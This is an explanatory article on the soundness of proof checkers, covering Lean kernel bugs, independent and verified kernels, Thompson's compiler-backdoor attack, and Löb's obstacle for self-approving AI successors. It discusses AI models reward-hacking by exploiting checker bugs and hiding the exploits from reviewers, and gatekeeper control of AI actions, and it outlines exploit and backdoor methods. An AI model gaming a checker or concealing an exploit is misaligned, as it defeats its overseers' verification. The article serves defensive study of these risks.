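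Comparator also cannot determine whether the trusted file states what its author meant. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver could fill it in with the conjecture itself and then prove that the two are equivalent, without settling the conjecture. The documentation therefore advises a further check, possibly by a person.

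### The Lean Kernel Arena

After the Collatz bug, Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers in the release notes for Lean 4.32.2. They also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares the programs, called kernels, that check Lean proofs. It had seven kernels in March and 36 entries in late November, although several of the entries are variants of one another. They are written in more than a dozen languages, including Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

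The Arena gives each program 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and ranks programs first by how few invalid proofs they accept. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, judged every proof correctly. Of the 36 entries, 15 rejected every invalid proof, 12 accepted none but declined to judge some, and nine accepted at least one.

The errors in these results also cluster. The nine entries wrongly accepted invalid proofs 29 times, and 16 of those errors came from five tests involving nested types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. One of the five produced errors in six entries. The faster version of a program called metalean wrongly accepted five invalid proofs, and the slower version accepted four of the same five. If their errors had been unrelated, there would probably have been no overlap.

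The Arena's test proofs are public, so developers can fix their programs until they pass. A perfect score therefore shows that a program resists known attacks, but is weaker evidence that it would resist new ones.

Running a second kernel can add little processor time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, while the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes about one minute. But a user who requires every kernel to agree will get false alarms. Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but wrongly rejected seven valid ones, including a large proof about the equations of fluid flow.

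On 30 further inputs, the Arena allows either answer, because nobody knows how to exploit them and they rarely matter in practice. The entries disagree on many of these inputs, as one would expect when a logic has no complete written definition.

### Giving the kernel less to do

Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and many of the bugs were in that part of the code. Isabelle and HOL Light, two other proof assistants, use software outside the kernel to build such types from simpler ones. The kernel checks each step, so a mistake in that software usually causes an error message instead of a false theorem.

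*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, raises this design question, but it also notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models brings part of this approach to Lean by translating inductive types into simpler forms and checking the result. It rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits for the equality bug, and its entry in the Arena answered every scored test correctly. It reduces how much of the official kernel a user has to trust, whereas another kernel of the usual design repeats the same complicated work and may go wrong in the same places.

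### A bet on whether experts would notice

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a false AI-written proof will deceive experts. The claim is that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and attracts discussion, for example because it seems to settle an important question. The claim also requires that at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof and take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could come from a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

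The bettor who expects this to happen points out that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. A model rewarded for every proof Lean accepts is also rewarded for exploiting a bug in Lean. This may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found bugs only when asked to look for them or also found some while trying to earn rewards. The same training might also make models good at hiding the exploit from people.

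The opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks experts would find the flaw in time. An exported proof cannot run code, so experts can examine it safely with many different tools, and an exploit is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, Lean reports an error when the faulty Collatz definition is written out as ordinary source code. Code that bypasses Lean's usual checks also needs distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. The opponent worries most about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading theorem statements.

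The Collatz case only modestly favours the opponent. Three days passed between publication and the bug report, although reviewers easily saw that the proof cheated. A disproof of a famous conjecture is also bound to arouse suspicion. Readers would be less suspicious of a false proof of something most mathematicians already believe, especially if it ran to millions of lines.

The opponent's best arguments also depend on people taking the time to investigate. No expert spends two days on each proof when a training program rewards thousands of them, or when a gatekeeper uses proofs to decide which of an AI's actions to allow. In those settings, a false proof only has to pass the software's check.

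## Can a proof checker be proved correct?

A proof checker can be proved correct. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has had a machine-checked proof of correctness since 2022, and a kernel for Lean has had one since October 2026. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, which caused most of the bugs in the previous section. Users still have to trust the program that checked the correctness proof, and trust that the formal model matches the real computer.

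### What Candle's theorem covers

HOL Light uses higher-order logic, in which formulas can be about numbers, sets and functions. Its kernel is a small collection of functions, roughly one for each rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Users can write any program on top of the kernel, because the programming language lets only the kernel create a value of the type "theorem". Robin Milner designed the language ML for this purpose, as Machine Logic recounts.

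HOL Light runs on OCaml, a dialect of ML with a function that relabels any value as any type. A program can use it to turn a false formula into a "theorem". Candle runs instead on CakeML, a dialect that has no such function and comes with a verified compiler. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Candle*, proved that whatever a user types in,

if the machine code exports a formula φ, then φ is valid in higher-order logic

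A formula φ is valid if it is true under every interpretation that satisfies the accompanying definitions and axioms. Candle exports these definitions and axioms along with φ, so if a user derives a false conclusion by adding a false axiom, that axiom will appear in the export.

The proof, in a related proof assistant called HOL4, combines four results:

1. The rules of higher-order logic lead from true premises only to true conclusions.
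2. The kernel's functions carry out these rules.
3. No user program can obtain a theorem except from the kernel.
4. The compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source code does, although it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

The first result assumes a universe of sets in which to interpret the formulas, because HOL4 cannot prove the consistency of a logic as strong as its own. The fourth result also covers the software that supports a running program. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, this includes memory management and arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Lean had faults in both of these in August.

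Several things remain in the trusted computing base:

- *The definitions* of higher-order logic and of validity, which people have to read and judge.
- *The computer*, including the operating system. The proof uses a mathematical model of the processor, the memory layout and calls to outside software. CakeML's developers have tested their processor models extensively, but tests cannot prove that a chip matches its model.
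- *A small C program* that connects Candle to the operating system, and the compiler for it.
- *HOL4*, including its logic, its kernel and the computer it ran on.

Trusting HOL4 here requires assuming less than trusting an ordinary checker, which accepts proofs from strangers and must reject every invalid proof an attacker can construct. HOL4 had to check only one proof, from researchers who had no reason to cheat, so a bug in HOL4 matters only if that proof happens to depend on it.

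The theorem covers only what Candle sends through a special output channel that the kernel controls. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, this channel leads to the ordinary screen output by default, so a hostile program could print text that merely looks like a theorem. To keep real theorems separate from such text, the user has to redirect the channel by editing the C program and rebuilding.

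CakeML's developers have used the same method for simpler checkers. Two of these check solvers' results in an annual competition for logic puzzles, and another checks results from mixed-integer linear programming, which can express questions about ReLU networks. If a neural network verifier produced a proof in a suitable format, a checker of this kind, itself verified down to its machine code, could confirm the proof. It would not confirm that the network had been translated correctly into constraints.

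### Lean4Lean: a complete checker with a partial proof

Lean's logic has more features than higher-order logic, so a checker for it is harder to verify. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) rewrites the official C++ kernel in Lean, where people can both run a program and prove theorems about it. The new checker is 20–50% slower than the original. On one processor core, it checked all of Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

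The proof compares this program with a written set of rules for Lean's logic. The rules determine which type an expression has and which expressions are equal by definition. Carneiro verified four central functions:

- When the function that works out types returns α for an expression e, the rules also give e the type α.
- When the function that compares expressions reports that two are equal, the rules also make them equal.
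- The two functions that simplify expressions return only results that are equal to the original.

Some expressions in Lean's logic can be simplified forever, so nobody can prove that the checker's functions for simplifying them always finish. Lean4Lean limits these functions to 1,000 nested calls and reports an error beyond that. The limit is high enough to check Mathlib, and the error is safe because Lean4Lean does not accept the proof.

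These results apply only while the library of earlier definitions stays fixed. The 2025 paper does not prove the correctness of the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the library, although a kernel is unusable without it. The proof also leaves out inductive types. Lean4Lean can check them, but Carneiro had not yet worked out exactly which equalities a declaration of such a type may add to the logic. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof was in the code for inductive types, and Lean4Lean had copied the bug. De Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that trying to finish the verification would have exposed it.

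Another gap is a statement called unique typing:

if e has type α and e has type β, then α and β are equal by definition

Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis presented this as a theorem, but the proof contains an error. It sorted typing arguments into levels and worked upwards from one level to the next. The proof relied on the claim that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives a result of level at most max(i, j), but the true limit is i + j. Substituting one level 3 expression into another could therefore produce an expression of level 6, which the proof had not yet covered. Carneiro still believes the statement but now calls it a conjecture. The proof that Lean4Lean works correctly depends on it, but Lean's consistency does not, because other arguments for consistency avoid it.

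The verification attempt also exposed a soundness bug in Lean itself. To save time, Lean stores a short summary with each expression, which includes whether any variables still lack a value. The summary has a fixed number of bits, and an enormous expression could overflow it. Lean then printed an error message but continued with the summary set to 0, which means the expression has no such variables.

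Carneiro found this when a proof about the summary would not go through, and then worked backwards to an exploit. Lean gives every type a level, to prevent paradoxes about types that contain themselves. The exploit takes a variable level u and applies

f(u) = max(0, u)

about 17 million times. This leaves the value of u unchanged but overflows the summary, so Lean treats the result as a constant. It then accepts that the result is the same for any two levels u and v, which makes levels 0 and 1 equal and leads to a contradiction.

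Lean now crashes in this situation instead of continuing, which stops the exploit but leaves a flaw in the verification. Lean4Lean's proof assumes that the stored summary is always correct, but Lean's definition of the summary still implies a maximum size. The assumption is therefore currently false, strictly speaking, although it fails only for expressions too large to occur in practice.

### MetaRocq and the order of work

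MetaRocq, a Rocq checker verified in Rocq, has a stronger theorem but covers less of the language. Its developers proved that it is sound and complete, so it accepts every correct proof in the part of Rocq it covers and rejects every incorrect one. No checker can do this for all of Lean, because no program can always decide whether Lean's rules make two expressions equal.

According to Carneiro, MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features that the library uses, one of which is the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x to f(x). MetaRocq's correctness proof also assumes that simplifying an expression always ends and that Rocq's test for whether recursive functions finish is correct. That test has caused soundness bugs in the past.

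MetaRocq's developers completed the proof for part of the language and are extending it, while Carneiro wrote a checker for the whole language and is filling in the proof. Carneiro's approach gave users a practical second kernel sooner, but the Collatz bug showed that a theorem about part of a checker does not rule out bugs in the rest.

### A verified kernel for all of Lean

After the bugs of July 2026, Joachim Breitner tried a different approach. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the first attempt, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small, separate system of set theory. Nobody would have had to prove the checker correct, because every proof it accepted would have come with its own evidence. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

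The successor, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof interprets each Lean type t as a set [t] and each expression e as an object [e]. If con-leche accepts that e has type t, then

[e] ∈ [t]

A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. Breitner could prove this theorem while unique typing was still a conjecture because it is about sets, not Lean's typing rules.

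The proof makes the strong assumption that the set theory behind this interpretation is consistent. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities too large for ZFC to prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in this extended set theory. A mathematician who accepts these axioms therefore has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

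De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the verified checker con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean 4.35.0 includes a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command also runs the kernels con-leche, Lean4Lean, nanoda and con-ron.

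The new kernel was soon used to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge published in November in 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche and nanoda both accepted the full exported proof, and that Lean4Lean accepted every file.

| Checker | Language | Prover behind the verification | Main gaps |
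|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | HOL Light | HOL4 | Match between the processor model and the chip; C interface |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Lean | Inductive types; adding definitions; unique typing |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | Rocq | Two language features; the test that recursion ends |
| con-leche | Lean | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime |

De Moura expected Carneiro to finish verifying Lean4Lean within a few months of October. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

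The argument that HOL4 had to check only one honest proof is weaker for con-leche, because an AI wrote the proof and Lean's official kernel, the program with the recent bugs, checked it. In principle, the AI could have exploited a kernel bug to "prove" its own checker correct. The risk seems small because Breitner has never seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, and other kernels can recheck the proof. It will shrink further once Lean4Lean has an independent proof.

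The size of projects may become a more pressing problem. One project has over 50 million lines, about four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of exporting a whole project to be checked by outside kernels will not work at that scale.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

A smaller kernel is easier to verify and leaves fewer places for bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who writes the blog Machine Logic and co-created Isabelle, argues that inductive types and recursive functions should not be in the kernel, because people can construct them from simpler principles.

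The even numbers are a small example. A rich kernel might have a built-in feature for declaring that 0 is even, that n + 2 is even whenever n is, and that nothing else is. In set theory, one can instead define

F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}

and take the even numbers to be the intersection of all sets X of whole numbers for which F(X) is contained in X. The principle of induction is then a theorem. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the numbers with that property form one of these sets X, so they include every even number.

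Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, especially for recursive functions, but Isabelle's developers have done it very generally. He considers it wasteful to store complete proofs for other programs to recheck. In July 2026, he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Three weeks later, the independent checker nanoda rejected two deliberate exploits that Lean's kernel had accepted.

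Defenders of rich kernels want proofs that also compute. In Lean, a function is a program that the kernel can run, so the kernel can prove that 12 × 12 = 144 by working out both sides. HOL Light's kernel can do very little evaluation, so other software has to break a calculation into many small inferences. Participants in a Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post gave computation in the kernel as a main reason for the design of Lean and Rocq, though some of them doubted that it was still a good one.

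A simple kernel can gain fast computation if someone first proves that the addition is safe. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a function for Candle that evaluates programs directly, with a proof that it is sound. A nearly identical version for HOL4 made one large calculation about ten times faster. The function enlarged Candle's kernel but not its trusted computing base, because the correctness proof covers the new code.

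Another compromise is to translate complex declarations into simpler ones. A translator can replace the nested type of trees from the previous section with two types that refer to each other, "tree" and "list of trees". It can then merge these into a single type whose members are tagged "tree" or "list of trees", so the kernel needs to handle only this last form. Lean 3 worked this way, but Lean 4 moved the handling of nested types into the kernel for speed. In *kernel extension* (2024), a discussion among Lean's developers, Breitner proposed moving it out again and said that the code for mutually dependent types was among the likeliest places for a soundness bug. The Collatz bug appeared two years later in the closely related code for nested types.

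Breitner's later tool, lean-inductive-models, reduces every inductive declaration to five basic types, such as equality and the natural numbers. It also proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the kernel's shortcuts for computing with the original type give correct results.

Con-leche makes this dispute less urgent, because its proof covers a kernel with all the complicated features. Complexity still creates work, since every change to the logic can require a change to the proof. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic while Breitner updates con-leche and its proof to match.

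### The compiler underneath

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code. Lean's compiler and a C compiler turn that source into the machine code the computer runs, which also relies on Lean's runtime. An error in either compiler or the runtime could make con-leche accept a false proof. The overflowing memory counter from August was in the runtime, so no theorem about the source code could cover it.

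Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, reduces this risk. Breitner had AI write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows the same checking algorithm. If a user runs both checkers, a false proof would have to get past Rust's compiler and runtime as well as Lean's. The proof about con-ron also depends on Aeneas translating Rust into Lean correctly.

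A compiler can also be malicious. Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, described an attack in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Applied to a proof checker, it would work like this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the checker. Whenever it compiles the checker, it adds an instruction to accept any proof that contains a secret pattern.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both changes whenever someone compiles a new version of it.
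3. The attacker compiles this compiler, installs the result and restores the original source code.

Nobody can find the attack by reading source code, because neither the checker's source nor the compiler's contains it. Recompiling the compiler does not remove it, because the installed version adds it again. The theorem about the checker's source code is still true, but the computer is running a different program.

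David Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling in the 2000s. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler and T a different compiler for the same language. Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from s. The defender computes

A₁ = T(s)
A₂ = A₁(s)

and compares A₂ with A(s), bit by bit. If A is honest, A₁ and A contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them, but both do what s describes. Both must therefore give the same output when they compile s, provided that compiling involves no random choices. If the outputs match, the compiler does what its source code describes, unless T contains the same attack. T can be old and slow, as long as it compiles s correctly.

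Wheeler's diverse double-compiling removes the need to trust one particular compiler file. It doesn't detect unintentional bugs in the source code s, because they appear in both outputs, which still match. It also requires trusting the computer that compares the files.

CakeML deals with mistakes and sabotage together. Its compiler is a function defined in HOL4's logic, and its developers proved that for every source program p,

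the machine code compile(p) behaves as p does

They then applied the function to the compiler's own source code s, working out the result b by logical inference inside HOL4:

compile(s) = b

These two theorems imply that the machine code b behaves as s does, so b is a correct compiler. No outside compiler was used to produce b, so none could have inserted Thompson's changes. Candle runs this compiler on everything the user types.

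An attacker could still target HOL4 itself. It is an ordinary program, and a compromised compiler could have altered it to accept a false theorem about b. The compiler would have to recognise HOL4's kernel and prepare a false result for this particular proof, which is much harder than adding a secret pattern to a checker. Rebuilding HOL4 with a different compiler and repeating the proof would make the attack harder still.

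The machine code also depends on the processor that runs it. In 2019, a team that included several of Candle's developers ran CakeML programs on Silver, a simple processor whose circuit design they had also verified. This removes the processor's design from the trusted computing base, but not the tools that turn the design into a circuit or the physical device. Candle runs on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, whose designs are secret and far more complicated. Repeating a check on another machine guards against random faults, and also against many design errors if that machine has a different make of processor.

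## Do Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out self-verification?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out one kind of self-verification. No consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true, or even that it never proves a contradiction. The correctness proofs for Candle and con-leche therefore had to assume something about set theory. But a proof assistant can still prove that a checker follows the assistant's own rules, and developers can prove particular programs safe.

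### How a theory can describe its own proofs

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for which a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. Suppose T includes basic arithmetic. One such theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T is consistent if it does not prove False.

A proof is a finite text, so a whole number can encode it. "Some number encodes a proof of P in T" is then a statement of arithmetic, and logicians write it as □P. Three facts let T reason about such statements:

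- *Recording.* If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can confirm by calculation that the proof is valid.
- *Joining.* T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together give a proof of Q.
- *Inner recording.* T proves □P → □□P, which is the recording fact proved inside T.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent T leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. The second is that a consistent T does not prove ¬□False, the statement that T is consistent. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

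if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

The formula □P → P means that P is true if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T proves this formula only when T also proves P.

### Proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → P)

Informally, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to their own code numbers, much as a program can print its own source code.

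Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by recording line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by joining.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by joining again.
5. □L → □□L, by inner recording.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the definition.
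9. □L, by recording line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is False. The formula □False → False means the same as ¬□False, the statement that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, Löb's theorem implies that T proves False. nLab's *Löb's theorem* derives the same result from a version of the theorem that holds inside T, □(□P → P) → □P.

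Even without these theorems, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. Given Gödel's theorem, such a proof would show that the theory is inconsistent. People who believe arithmetic is consistent rely on other reasons, such as long experience and proofs in stronger theories.

Consistency is also weaker than soundness. If T is consistent, then adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" gives another consistent theory. But consistency is enough for many safety claims, because a consistent T never proves a false claim of the form "for every n, check n succeeds", where a computer can run each check. "This program never enters a forbidden state" has this form if check n covers the first n steps. If such a claim were false, some check would fail, and T could prove that it fails by working through the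 check's steps. If T also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent.

### Where the approval fails

These theorems pose a problem for a machine that builds its own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent machine reasons in T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule. Write S(a) for "action a is safe". By examining the successor's code, the parent can prove

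for every action a: if the successor takes a, then □S(a)

To approve the successor, it needs

for every action a: if the successor takes a, then S(a)

The missing step is □S(a) → S(a), for every a. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if T also proves that the action is safe. If T proved it for all actions, T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones, so a sound theory cannot prove it for all actions.

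A parent that could instead predict each of its successor's actions and prove them safe one by one would have little use for the successor.

The parent can act on its own proofs because a finished proof of S(a) establishes S(a) in T. It cannot approve a machine that acts on proofs in the same theory, because it would know only that some proof of S(a) exists, which does not establish S(a) in T. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that a machine has the same problem when it reasons about its own future actions.

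The obstacle blocks only this one argument. For example, if the successor's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, the parent may be able to prove the successor's actions safe without considering what the successor can prove.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that improves itself by proof. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its initial code and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. One part of the program works on problems while another searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves that

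expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for another. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, because consistent axioms that describe the wrong hardware can still lead to harmful rewrites.

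According to Schmidhuber, a proof of the inequality also covers every later rewrite that the new code will make, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof for each level of self-improvement. That is correct once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem makes some of these proofs hard to find.

Two of Schmidhuber's examples show the difference. In one, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever over and over, but its initial code begins with a long set-up phase. The new code just presses the lever and never acts on another proof, so the machine can show by simple calculation that switching is better.

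In the other example, the new code doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that this may be easy to justify. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they lead to are real improvements, and the machine needs □P → P to prove that in general. It would have to justify the change in another way, perhaps by showing that the faster code leaves more time for solving problems.

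Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and argues that people could not do much about those either. This argument is unconvincing for the faster searcher, because people who believe the axioms are true can reasonably use that belief to approve the searcher, while the machine cannot.

The recent paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, relies on estimates instead of proofs. It studies coding agents that edit their own code and finds that an agent's score on programming tests can be a poor guide to how much its later versions will improve.

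### Stronger theories and reflection

The parent can avoid this obstacle by reasoning in a stronger theory than the successor. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom □P → P for every statement P of T, where □ still means provability in T. Logicians call such axioms a reflection principle. A parent that reasons in T₁ can infer P from □P, so it can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T. For safety claims of the form "every check succeeds", adding the single axiom "T is consistent" to T is enough.

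The successor can then approve only machines with a theory weaker than T. If the first machine starts 100 levels up, the sequence can include only 100 approvals. Starting above all the finite levels does not remove the limit, because the first machine must choose a particular finite level for its successor, and that level limits the number of later approvals. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although self-improvement is supposed to make successors more capable.

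Lean's type levels form a ladder of this kind. Lean's logic matches set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals (see the previous section). So for any particular n, Lean can prove that the part of its logic using only the first n levels is consistent, but it cannot prove this for all n at once. Any Lean proof uses only finitely many levels, so it belongs to a part that Lean can prove consistent.

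Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each with axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. The simplest version is inconsistent, because U₀ can prove that its own proofs carry over to U₁, and therefore that whatever U₀ itself proves is true. They therefore added a condition to the axioms, so that Uₙ can use what Uₙ₊₁ proves only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory.

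Each theory can confirm the condition for any particular number by calculation, so endless approval is possible in principle. But U₀ also proves that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. Few people would want a powerful machine to reason from a theorem that is almost certainly false.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that a machine could keep the belief that its logic is sound separate from the logic itself, as people do, and revise the belief if experience contradicts it. A commenter points out that the logic and the belief together form a new system. A machine using this system can trust machines that use only the original logic, but not machines that share its belief. The post's author replies that a machine building a successor needs to trust only the successor's proofs in the original logic. That is enough for one successor, but a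 successor without the belief cannot approve a third machine in the same way.

Another approach gives up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to machines that reason with probabilities. His observation did not show that such machines would approve their successors, but *Understanding Trust* sketches results of that kind for machines that maximize expected utility.

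### Checking each proof, or stating the assumption

A simpler method is to have a fixed checker examine each proof as it arrives, like the "gatekeeper" in plans for guaranteed safe AI. Each valid proof then establishes S(a) directly, so nobody has to establish □S(a) → S(a) in advance.

The successor can keep improving by any method. But the checker must stay in place and examine every action, and the successor cannot replace it with one that accepts a stronger theory. A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on machines that approve their successors, similarly proposes a "fixed meta level" above an AI that can become very powerful, because this may make the AI's properties easier to prove.

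Developers can also state what they are assuming. If S(a) has the "every check succeeds" form, then T proves

T is consistent → (□S(a) → S(a))

by the argument given earlier for such claims. The parent can therefore prove that the successor's actions will all be safe if T is consistent.

Suppose developers also require every machine to put the same checker in any successor it builds. Then every action in every generation has a valid proof in T, and one assumption, the consistency of T, covers them all. The machines cannot prove that T is consistent, so the developers have to assume it when they design the system. They also have to accept that no generation will act on proofs in a stronger logic.

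Proof assistants already work with stated assumptions. Carneiro notes that Gödel's theorem prevents Lean from directly proving its own unconditional soundness. The correctness theorem for Lean4Lean doesn't need such a proof, because it covers only whether the program follows Lean's written rules. Carneiro plans to formalise a separate proof that the rules are consistent if certain large infinities exist.

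Gödel's theorem also makes it hard to prove that a checker always finishes. In many logics of this kind, people prove consistency by showing that every expression has a fully simplified form and that no simplified expression is a proof of False. Proving that simplification always ends therefore requires assumptions about as strong as consistency. This is one reason MetaRocq's correctness proof assumes that simplification ends, and Lean4Lean limits nested calls instead of relying on such a proof.

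### Compilers that improve themselves

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes compilers as a test case for AI safety. A compiler that can compile its own source code can produce a faster version of itself. Suppose developers have proved a theorem like CakeML's, which states that the compiler's output always behaves as the source program does, for the first compiler, C₀. If they have proved the same about a compiler with source code s, then C₁ = C₀(s) is also correct. By induction, so are C₂ = C₁(s) and every later version.

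Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because the argument never relies on inferring that a statement is true from the existence of a proof. The developers prove a theorem about behaviour once and apply it repeatedly, and the later compilers do not act on new proofs.

CakeML's compiler already compiles itself in this way, but most verified compilers cannot. CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is written in Rocq's language. Fiat Cryptography's compiler accepts only a small part of the language it is written in.

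If the compiler's output depends only on the source code, the improvement soon stops because C₃ is identical to C₂, for the same reason that the two outputs match in diverse double-compiling. The proposed compiler searches through many possible translations in parallel. If the search has a time limit, a faster version could examine more translations and find better ones. A new compiling method would need new source code and a new proof, which the developers could check with an ordinary kernel.

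The theorem also guarantees only the property it states. A compiler can choose among many correct translations of a program. If it serves several customers, its choices could reveal one customer's confidential code to another, even though every translation is correct. Its response time could leak the same information. The author suggests defining a set of fully determined behaviours, all known to be safe, and letting the system choose one.

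A self-improving AI system would need a specification that serves the same purpose as "behaves as the source program does". That specification is harder to define, because people want a more capable successor to behave differently from its predecessor.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Henry Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

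The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops on w. Suppose some program q has the property and a program that never answers lacks it. We can then write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result and then does whatever q does. If M stops, the new program computes the same thing as q and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never answers and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem. If programs that never answer do have the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation.

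Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe.
- Nobody can prove that this particular program is safe.

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior satisfies a given nontrivial safety property. It does not follow that we cannot prove a particular program safe. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever returns an odd number, but we can prove in one line that a program that doubles any whole number it receives never does.

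A verifier can also leave hard cases undecided, as neural network verifiers do when they run out of time. Developers can avoid having to judge arbitrary programs by writing a program and its proof together and abandoning designs they cannot prove safe.

Gödel's theorem does provide examples of safe programs that T cannot prove safe. One such program searches for a proof of False in T and does something harmful if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program searches forever and does no harm. But T cannot prove the program harmless, because that would also prove T consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove the program harmless. The example is artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that useful AI systems resemble it.

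### Is safe general AI unverifiable?

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no AI can be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. The preprint covers fixed systems, self-modifying systems and chains of supervisors. Its main theorems about fixed and self-modifying systems rest on standard results, but its conclusions go well beyond them.

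For fixed systems, the preprint uses Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can correctly judge every program. It then describes the safety of an individual general AI as undecidable, but undecidability applies only to questions with infinitely many cases. For a single program the answer is either yes or no, so a program that simply prints the right answer decides the question. People may still lack a proof of which answer is right.

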